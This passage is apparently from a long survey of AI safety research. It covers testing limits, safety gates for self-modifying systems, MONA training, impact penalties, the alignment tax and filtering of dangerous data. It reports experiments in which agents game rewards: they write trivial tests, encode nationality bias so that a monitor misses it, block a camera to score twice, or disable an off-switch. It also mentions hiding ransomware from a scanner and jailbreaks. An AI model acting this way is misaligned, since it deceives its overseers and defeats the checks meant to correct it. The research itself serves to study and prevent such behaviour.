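The argument for an exclusive choice weakens again when people accept some risk. Suppose developers pick 3,000 test situations at random from those an AI will meet in use, and it behaves safely in all of them. If it failed 0.1% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, even though no algorithm can decide, for every situation, whether the AI will behave safely. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests.

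This reasoning applies to a fixed system whose tests resemble its real work. A self-modifying system could pass every test on a known list after each change and still fail on the first case that wasn't on the list. An AI that recognised when people were testing it could do the same.

Even a correct average can hide the cases that matter. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research has to put limits on the worst outcomes, including ones an adversary tries to cause, and that a 99.9% test score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time will fail about a thousand times in a million actions. That rate is the same whether all the failures are misfiled orders or one of them is a shipment of something lethal.

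Pérez-Acle's simulations tested safety checkers on random programs and on programs designed to defeat them. Only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the experiment, a test that covered the first eight steps missed 30.2%. A test that covered 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when Pérez-Acle generated a program to defeat each checker, all seven faster checkers were wrong about the program aimed at them, and only the checker that ran the program for the full time allowed was right. Accepting a small risk therefore solves much of the problem for ordinary programs and very little of it for programs designed to get past the checker. Random programs are a poor guide to which kind a capable AI would write, because that depends partly on what the AI is trying to do.

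In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers an AI that proposes changes to itself and a gate that approves or rejects each change based on some of its measurable features. Scrivens assumes that a harmful change could have any set of features that a good one could. Under this assumption, a gate with zero risk of approving a harmful change can't approve any good ones either.

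When the gate may make some mistakes, its usefulness rises smoothly. Scrivens works out the best possible gate for the case in which the features of good and harmful changes follow two bell curves of equal spread. If *h* is the share of harmful changes that the gate approves, and the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart, then

share of good changes approved = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*h*) + 1)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*. The formula gives these results.

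| Harmful changes approved | Good changes approved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 39% |

The curve has no jump, but it can still produce a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a project is worth running only if the gate approves at least 20% of good changes. To approve that many, the gate must also let through about 3.3% of harmful ones. That makes it workable for a developer who can tolerate 5% of harmful changes getting through, but not for one who will tolerate only 1%.

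As the number of proposed changes grows, a fixed limit on total risk forces the gate to reject a larger share of good ones. Suppose the developer sets the limit so that the gate would approve one harmful change, on average, if every proposal were harmful. If every proposal were good instead, the gate could approve about 9 out of 100 but only about 87 out of a million. Good and harmful changes may also be harder to tell apart in practice than the formula assumes. Scrivens reports separations below a tenth of a standard deviation in three physical control systems. At a tenth of a standard deviation, a gate that approves 1% of harmful changes approves only about 1.3% of good ones.

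A gate that relies on a proof can do better, because it can approve some good changes with zero risk of approving a harmful one. Someone first shows that the original system is safe with some margin *m*, and that changing its settings by one unit can shift its behaviour by at most *L*. The gate then approves any version whose settings are less than *m*/*L* away from the original. Similarly, someone ten metres from a cliff edge can safely take nine steps blindfolded if no step is longer than a metre.

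Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, adjusting 147,456 of its settings. All 50 sampled changes inside the approved range were safe, but so were 92 of 100 changes outside it, which the gate would have rejected. "Safe" here only meant that the model did not become twice as bad at predicting text, a much weaker standard than preventing a catastrophe. Scrivens also estimated *L* from trials and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the zero is only as reliable as that estimate. Every approved version also stays close to the original, and to go further, a developer has to show that a new starting point is safe.

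Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that accepting some risk offers no lasting way out, because the acceptable risk shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Yao borrows a rule from the study of industrial accidents:

*F* × *N*^α ≤ *k*

*F* is how often people will accept an accident that kills *N* people, *k* is a constant, and α is at least 1. If α is exactly 1, an accident that would kill a thousand times as many people has to be a thousand times rarer. If the potential damage grows without limit, the acceptable error rate approaches zero. Yao also argues that checking a system's safety is coNP-complete even when some error is allowed. For problems in this class, the time known methods need can grow exponentially in the worst case.

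A bounded design, however, stops at a fixed level of capability, where the acceptable risk is small but still above zero. Yao also assumes that a safety check must cover every possible input, but a problem that is extremely hard in the worst case can be manageable for systems designed to be easy to check. One of Yao's three options is to limit AI to a level at which people can still verify its safety.

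Yao is right, though, that people can't apply the risk tolerance they set for a chatbot to a system that could kill millions. In the first example, the cheapest safeguards left a width of 0.5. If higher stakes led people to demand a lower risk, and this moved *D* from 9 to 8.4, the width would fall to −0.1 with the same system and safeguards.

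## What happens when the bound on a design is loosened by degrees

The examples for the width formula used invented numbers, but for two kinds of bounded design, researchers have loosened the bound a little at a time and recorded what the system did. One is MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Google DeepMind's method for training approval-bounded agents. The other is the *impact penalty*, which deducts points from a system for changing the world around it. Nearly all the tests are small, and many use *gridworlds*, toy environments in which an agent moves from square to square.

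### What MONA rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

reward now + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …

Here γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA keeps the first term and puts the overseer's estimate of later usefulness, the approval, in place of the rest:

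reward now + approval

Only the training is short-sighted. The agent can still carry out a plan with many steps if the overseer understands the plan well enough to approve of each one.

Farquhar and colleagues use a simple causal model to prove that this training gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action look good to a human rater. It could also pick up a habit of cheating from another part of its training.

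Developers could instead watch for cheating and penalise it, but this can backfire. Suppose an AI being trained to make money discovers that it can email people ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware. But if the developers deduct reward whenever the scanner goes off, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the AI to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, because compressed code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer.

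### Three chances to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues built three tests in which an agent could earn extra reward by cheating over several steps and compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on each.

In the programming test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model now several generations old, wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent submitted a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on self-written tests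 but lower on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

In the loan test, an agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. It gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. An honest agent, which ignored nationality, could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

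The ordinary agents scored above 0.4, but a monitor that penalised any hint of nationality deducted less than 0.002 out of a possible 1. The agents had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to base the decision on the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

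The third test is a gridworld of sixteen squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses a hundredth of a point per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data that DeepMind released, that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did what they wanted in 99.9%. But its overseer was close to ideal, because the researchers had computed the approval from a correct solution to the game.

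Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction in which two agents could have colluded to keep prices low. They left it out of their main results because agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled into collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

In the three main tests, MONA earned less measured reward but did better at the intended task, so the alignment tax on that task was negative. But the designers built the tests so that the extra reward came from cheating. None of the tests contained an honest equivalent of Move 37, a brilliant strategy whose value the overseer couldn't see, so none could measure what MONA loses when such a strategy exists.

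### Turning MONA's dials

One way to loosen the bound is to lengthen each step. An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a single step, and longer steps leave more room for this. In the programming experiment, for example, it could have written a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely shorter than the length at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. A weak agent can take long steps, but a strongly superhuman one might need very short ones, and nobody knows how short.

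Another adjustable setting is the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count in training. The method is MONA when the horizon is one step and ordinary reinforcement learning when it spans the whole task. At settings in between, the agent gets credit for real rewards over the next few steps, and approval stands in for later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the whole range of horizons in the camera game. When the approval was perfect, a one-step horizon was enough for the intended behaviour, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, agents with short horizons often failed to do the task, those with somewhat longer horizons did it properly, and those with the longest cheated. Even with large errors, agents at some horizon performed well without cheating. The game therefore has a small middle region, measured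 in steps of foresight rather than capability.

The researchers could also change the size of the region where the agent did the job without cheating. In a version with four boxes, they varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further they could extend the horizon before it cheated. On larger grids, both the job and the cheat required longer horizons, so both ends of the region moved up.

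The researchers knew what the cheat was and how many steps it took. Developers of a real system usually won't, and Farquhar and colleagues say those developers would have to guess conservatively. A longer horizon doesn't always help the agent, either. In one decision problem the researchers built, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the path that looks best over two steps ends badly.

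Developers can also change how the overseer forms the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

1. The overseer works out how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do it.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on from there.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
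4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and bases the approval on the reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
6. The agent finishes the task for real, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main language-model experiments relied on estimates of usefulness. A variant of the loan test instead had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and based the approval on how that decision turned out. The cheating came back, with the agent learning to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The protection therefore fails somewhere between a forecast and a real outcome, but two settings are too few to show whether it fails gradually.

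Heath began to fill in the range by replacing the near-ideal overseer in the camera game with simple classifiers trained on examples. Approval was the classifiers' estimated probability that the agent was behaving as intended, minus their estimated probability that it was cheating. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of games.

The agents had little training, which may explain part of this apparently enormous alignment tax. Heath gave them at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. He also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The study covered horizons of only one and four steps, so it can't show where a middle region would begin or end with a learned overseer.

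### How far the overseer can see

Approval limits an agent to plans whose value the overseer can foresee. A MONA agent might play Move 37 by chance during training and win the game because of it, without becoming any more likely to play it again.

This limit is higher than the overseer's own skill, because people can recognise many good plans they couldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total reward a human expert could expect to collect by taking over afterwards. An agent that perfectly maximises immediate reward plus this approval will do at least as well as the expert from every position, since it can choose a different action from the expert whenever that action scores higher. If approval is based on perfect play instead of the expert's play, the agent will play perfectly.

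The proofs don't cover what happens as an overseer improves from expert to perfect. In the camera game, agents gradually did the job more consistently as the errors in the approval shrank. But progress on a particular job could be sudden. Imagine a treatment that combines four drugs, in which any three are useless without the fourth. An overseer who can think through only three drugs at a time sees no reason to approve the first one, but an overseer who can think through four does. Better overseers might therefore raise an agent's average performance across many jobs by degrees, even though this job would go from impossible to possible all at once.

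Stronger overseers can also make cheating possible again. In the loan test, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without saying where the reward would come from. An overseer who relied on the market would then approve the cheat.

### A penalty for side effects

An impact penalty lets an agent plan any distance ahead but lowers its score for the changes it causes. Yudkowsky and alexei counted a reliable way to keep side effects small among the things that could make a limited AI pivotal. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, but *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty that doesn't need such a list.

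*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses a set of extra goals, which can be random. The agent never has to pursue them. The penalty measures how much an action changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

In this formula, *s* is the agent's situation and *a* is the action. *Qᵢ* is the most reward the agent could expect to collect on extra goal *i* after taking that action, or after doing nothing for a step. The sum runs over all the extra goals. The agent then maximises

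*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

where *R* is the reward for its real task and the scale is the total it could achieve on the extra goals after doing nothing for a step. Dividing by the scale means that the units of the extra goals don't matter. The weight λ is the dial. At zero the agent ignores its side effects, and as λ rises it becomes more cautious.

If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer achieve anything that requires the vase, so the penalty can reflect the damage even when it is based on random goals. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise the agent could prevent people from switching it off without penalty, because staying on lets it achieve more.

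Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a careful route, which earns 1 point and has a total scaled penalty of 1, or by a destructive shortcut, which earns 1.1 points and has a penalty of 1.3. Doing nothing earns 0. Each option's score is its points minus λ times its penalty, so the agent takes the shortcut if λ is below one third, takes the careful route if λ is between one third and 1, and does nothing if λ is above 1. The scores change smoothly with λ, but the agent's choice changes abruptly at one third and at 1.

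Turner and colleagues found the same order of behaviours. In one of their gridworlds, the agent has to reach a goal without getting a crate stuck in a corner. At small values of λ, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. At the default value of 0.67, it reached the goal and left the crate retrievable. Above 1, agents never reached a goal in any of the gridworlds. Reaching it ended the game, which made the extra goals unachievable, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the net reward for success was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

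One suggestion is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is a sensible way to loosen a bound, but it works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful.

Whether it does can depend on how the designer calculates the penalty. Another gridworld tested whether the agent would disable its off-switch to reach the goal. A simple version of AUP looked only one moment ahead. It barely penalized disabling the switch, because the agent could also wait a moment and disable it then. This version left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, which was too high for it to reach the goal in the other gridworlds, so no single λ achieved both. A version that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the game got the best result in all five gridworlds at a λ of 0.67, while an ordinary reinforcement learner did so in two.

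Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to much larger grids based on the Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to simple rules. With a single random extra goal, their agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with what they call "modest overhead". But *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. Existing measures need to observe the environment's state, and an AI agent working on the open internet can't observe all of it.

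### Penalties that name the harm

Researchers have since applied penalties to language models, mostly by telling the system what counts as harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents do favours for one another, some of which damage an absent team's work. Among favours set up as traps, a penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because an automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier favours seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

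*RLVP* (2026) reports that a penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold with no measurable loss of task success. But the small model in that test rarely completed the task even without the penalty, so its success rate had little room to fall. A separate set of system-administration and customer-service tasks is more informative. On those tasks, a penalty for breaking stated rules, such as a rule against repeating a request someone has just refused, brought violations close to zero while task success stayed high.

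The closest descendant of AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the extra goals with scores from a panel of overseers, and they let λ adjust itself to meet a target rate of harm:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

With a step size η of 0.1 and a target of 10%, an action that does one unit of harm raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so it takes nine harmless actions to offset one harmful one.

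In the game experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures. Five overseers based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored Sonnet's options for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The table gives averages over ten runs of each setting.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
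| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Neither game shows a sharp change from one penalty setting to the next. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest penalty removed about two fifths of the violations without visibly lowering the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a similar limit lowered the reward by about a fifth. Rewards varied a lot from run to run, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

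Overman and Bayati prove that the agent always takes the safe default action once the penalty weight λ exceeds some finite value. Each alternative loses to the default when λ reaches the alternative's advantage divided by its penalty. This threshold differs between actions, so an average over many choices changes gradually even though each choice flips at a single value of λ.

They also show that a lower weight is enough to prevent harm when overseers can clearly tell harmful actions from the default. If a poorer overseer in the earlier example gave the destructive shortcut a penalty of 1.1 instead of 1.3, the agent would take the shortcut at every weight below 1 and do nothing at every weight above 1, so no weight would make it take the careful route.

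A fixed weight can also be too low at one time and too high at another. Overman and Bayati tested this in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, an AUP agent with its weight, λ, fixed at 0.2 did 88 units of harm, while the self-adjusting agent did 61. In winter, the fixed agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the self-adjusting agent visited 36. But the self-adjusting agent also did more harm in winter, 55 units compared with 19 for the fixed agent.

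Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm the correct trade-off, since each square holds fewer animals and the agent explores more. The extra harm also follows from the design, which is set to a chosen rate of harm and relaxes whenever the actual rate falls below it. They acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight goes up only after harm occurs, which is too late if the first harm is irreversible.

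### Can a penalty do without human values?

AUP was attractive partly because nobody had to tell the agent what people care about. But Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, argued that it would be hard to design an impact penalty that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and still lets the AI do useful work.

One of Shah's examples was AlphaGo. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, a program that beat the best players would have been a catastrophe. A penalty that prevented every catastrophe would have to forbid AlphaGo in that world. But a penalty that doesn't depend on values would be the same in both worlds, so it would have to forbid AlphaGo here too, where it was a harmless success.

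Shah said this was not a proof. Turner replied that nobody had yet described a catastrophe with a low objective impact, and that researchers could adjust the formula if AUP was too strict. Victoria Krakovna, whose earlier impact measure is a special case of AUP, largely agreed with Shah in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, had brought up the example of someone deliberately directing a hurricane at an important city. It is hard to explain why the hurricane is a side effect and some other change to the world isn't without mentioning that people care about one more than the other.

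The early gridworlds are a weak test of Shah's objection. A crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many possible goals, so random goals are enough to detect it. "Useful work" in these tests also meant little more than reaching a square. The language-model results fit the objection better, because their designers got useful behaviour by giving up independence from values. They specified the rules, the injured team or the ethical qualities that mattered.

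Shah saw a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties, but a designer can weaken it by putting some human values into the penalty, so the objection doesn't establish the either-or view. Such a penalty protects only against harms that people or their overseers can recognise, just as MONA rewards only plans whose value an overseer can foresee.

### From small tests to powerful systems

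Small tests of a method would probably find a range where it is useful, even if it later failed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that pursue an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In its mathematical model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify the stand-in with an astronomical amount of detail. But if the designers limit the agent's capabilities enough, pursuing the same stand-in gives better results than acting without any information about what people want. The paper calls this result "Goldilocks' Law".

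We should therefore expect good results with a weak agent both from methods that will keep working and from methods that will fail at higher capability. Goldilocks' Law also guarantees only some improvement over present performance, which might be enough for a product but could be far too little for a pivotal act.

Testers can easily see where an agent stops being useful, because it fails at its job. To find where it becomes dangerous, they have to recognise the danger. In the camera game they could, because they had designed the cheat themselves.

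## Whether safety draws on the same abilities as usefulness

A safety limit reduces an AI's usefulness much more when it removes an ability the job needs. Mateusz's drug-research assistant would be nearly as useful without the ability to persuade people, but it needs to know which molecules are poisonous, even though that knowledge is dangerous.

If developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, they can improve the useful ones without making the system more dangerous. Safety then requires giving up little usefulness, and the middle region is wide. If the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same, making the system more useful also makes it more dangerous. A middle region then exists only for jobs that need less of that ability than causing a catastrophe would, and it may be narrow or absent.

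Mateusz's Goldilocks Zone requires separation, while Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal acts assumes that separation fails.

### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats the question geometrically. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. A common hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of all such lists. For example, shifting the numbers in one direction makes the model more likely to refuse a request, and shifting them in another makes it better at algebra. Young assumes that safety and each capability have such directions. The answer then depends on the angle α between them.

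The space can be pictured as a map on which safety lies due north. Safety training can move the model at most 100 metres, because developers penalise large changes to a network that already works. If capability lies 60° clockwise from north, the model can keep its capability unchanged only by moving at right angles to that direction. The safer of the two such routes heads 30° west of north. After 100 metres, the model is about 87 metres further north, so it has made about 87% of the possible safety gain with no change in capability.

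For a single capability, Young's *tax rate* is

τ = cos² α

and the share of the safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is √(1 − τ). At 60°, τ is 0.25 and the share is √0.75, or about 0.87. If capability may change by an amount *x*, the largest possible safety gain is

safety gain = *x* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *x*²)

where *B* is the largest change that training may make, 100 metres on the map. This is a frontier in the strict sense, since Young proves that training can reach every point on the curve and none beyond it.

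Developers usually want to protect many capabilities, and the tax rates can add up. Suppose several capabilities lie at right angles to one another and each is 60° from safety. With three of them, the joint tax rate is 0.75, and protecting them all leaves only half the safety gain. With four, the joint rate is 1 and no safety gain remains. A developer who checked each capability separately would find a rate of 0.25 every time and could easily miss the combined effect.

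### The missing sign

Squaring the cosine hides whether safety and capability help or hurt each other. The table follows from Young's equation and gives every change as a percentage of *B*.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0% | +100% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87% | +50% |
| 90° | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 120° | 0.25 | 87% | −50% |
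| 180° | 1 | 0% | −100% |

The tax rate and the free share are the same at 60° and at 120°. The two angles differ when developers want the remaining 13%. At 60°, a walker who heads straight north also moves 50 metres in the direction of capability, so the model becomes both safer and more capable. At 120°, the same walk loses 50 metres of capability, though giving up only 10 metres still raises the safety gain from 87 metres to 91.

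A tax rate of 1 is even more ambiguous. It can describe the best case for a developer, in which the two directions coincide and any gain in safety is an equal gain in capability, or the worst case, in which they are opposite and any gain in safety is an equal loss of capability.

The second version of Young's paper, from March 2026, has the same problem. Young still says a tax rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, and calls the trade-off at α = 0 "linear and unavoidable". But at that angle the equation reduces to *safety gain = x*, so safety and capability rise together. Other passages fit the equation better. Young allows for a "negative tax", where improving a capability also improves safety, and suggests that a capable model might be harder to misuse when the two directions coincide. Reporting the cosine as well as its square would remove the confusion, since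 only a negative cosine means a conflict.

### The part that shrinks with size

Young also works out whether larger models should have a lower tax. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, and unrelated ones overlap slightly by accident. If *m* unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a network with *d* dimensions, they add *m*/*d* to the tax rate on average. In 4,000 dimensions, 400 such capabilities add 0.1. Doubling the number of dimensions halves this to 0.05, but if the number of capabilities doubles too, it stays at 0.1.

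Some overlap remains however large the network becomes, because some abilities use the same skills. In Young's example, persuasive and manipulative writers both have to work out what readers believe, choose a framing that moves them and anticipate their objections. Young thinks advanced chemistry may be similar.

People who expect larger models to solve the problem and people who don't may therefore both be right, but about different capabilities. Young proposes that future work test this by measuring each capability's tax across models of several sizes. As models grow, the tax should keep shrinking if the overlap is accidental and level off above zero if it is permanent.

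Developers may have some control even over the permanent part. Young attributes it to the tasks and to which things occur together in the training data. If two abilities overlap only because the same documents teach both, changing the documents might separate them, but this won't help if one skill serves both purposes.

The model covers only small changes to an existing network, a narrower scope than its conclusions suggest. Young warns that after a large change, the safety and capability directions may themselves have shifted. The model therefore can't predict the result of training a new network with certain data left out. It also doesn't cover limits outside the network, such as an approval step or a lack of internet access.

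### What safety training costs language models

Measurements of the tax go back to training on human feedback. Lin and colleagues found that this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

A much larger loss appeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two versions of the responses, one with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal and one with long chains of thought. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

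| Version of the model | Average score on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long chains of thought | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Training on long chains of thought lowered the reasoning score by 7 points instead of 31 and removed about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training.

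Test scores can fall because safety and reasoning use the same parts of the network, or because the training may have overwritten something it didn't need to touch. Another of the team's results points to the second cause. When they trained a different reasoning model, LIMO, on the long chains of thought, its score on a hard science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO lost ability without becoming safer, so these methods can fall well short of the best achievable trade-off between safety and ability.

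*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. This definition is practical, but it measures the loss from one training run, including any loss that a better method would have avoided. Young's frontier instead describes the smallest loss that safety requires.

Testing better training methods should show how much of the loss was avoidable. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of teaching three small models to refuse. *Full-parameter training* can change every number in the network. *Low-rank training* freezes the original network and trains a small add-on, which can change the network's behaviour in only a few directions. Both used the same 4,000 examples of *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request. The table shows how often jailbreaks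 from one test succeeded and how the models scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4 |
| | Full-parameter | 0.1% | 67.2 |
| | Low-rank | 7.8% | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5 |
| | Full-parameter | 0.1% | 9.3 |
| | Low-rank | 0.5% | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7% | 56.8 |
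| | Full-parameter | 0.0% | 6.3 |
| | Low-rank | 7.2% | 53.4 |

The two scores below 10 are lower than a model would get by guessing among four options, so the models had probably not lost that much ability. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests, which means that much of the apparent loss of ability came from refusals.

Low-rank training avoided most of the damage, though the losses on the knowledge test were still 1.4%, 1.8% and, for Mistral, 6.1%. Young calculates that a low-rank add-on should disturb an unrelated capability by about 0.2% and calls that consistent with the results, but the fit is loose. Young doesn't offer such results as evidence for the geometric model, because other models would fit them too.

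Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, control the direction of each change more precisely. They run the model on 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and code, and record the numbers *K* that enter a layer of the network. If *W* is the layer's original settings and Δ is the change from safety training, the layer's new output is

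(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK* + Δ*K*

They remove the part of Δ that makes Δ*K* nonzero, so the output for those questions stays the same while the output for harmful requests can still change.

This method cut the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and left its mathematics score almost unchanged at 75%. On a harder safety test, the rate fell only from 41.9% to 19.5%. Llama 3-8B lost about 3 points on an instruction-following test, its largest loss on the seven ability tests.

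Developers still face a trade-off between ability and safety. Niu and colleagues found that using more ordinary questions to define *K* protected the model's ability better but made it less safe, because training could change it in fewer directions. Developers also have to decide how close to zero Δ*K* must be, and a stricter choice again favours ability over safety.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also reports strong results from low-rank safety training, though a model with 14 billion parameters still did slightly worse at mathematics and programming. When the researchers removed the part of the safety change that overlapped most with the original network, safety scores dropped, so that part had contributed to safety. Making the rest of the change somewhat larger compensated for the drop, and the best setting did better than ordinary low-rank training.

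Other methods change the examples or protect particular parts of the network. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites evidence that shorter chains of thought give a better trade-off. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, however, the shortest ones did the most damage, so length alone evidently doesn't determine the tax. They suspect that examples resembling a model's own way of thinking do less harm. *SAVeR²* uses a warm-up stage, examples of moderate difficulty and rewards that a program can check.

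These results suggest that most of the 31-point loss came from the training method. They don't measure how much of it did, because the better methods were mostly tested on smaller models and different questions. But they do show that teaching a model to refuse doesn't have to make it much worse at mathematics.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain that information. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and alter, because a little further training can undo the refusals. Some developers have therefore tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material at all.

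In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They used a keyword search to flag documents containing at least two terms connected to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

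The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability. They also resisted an attempt to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Suitable text for such an attack may be expensive. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make.

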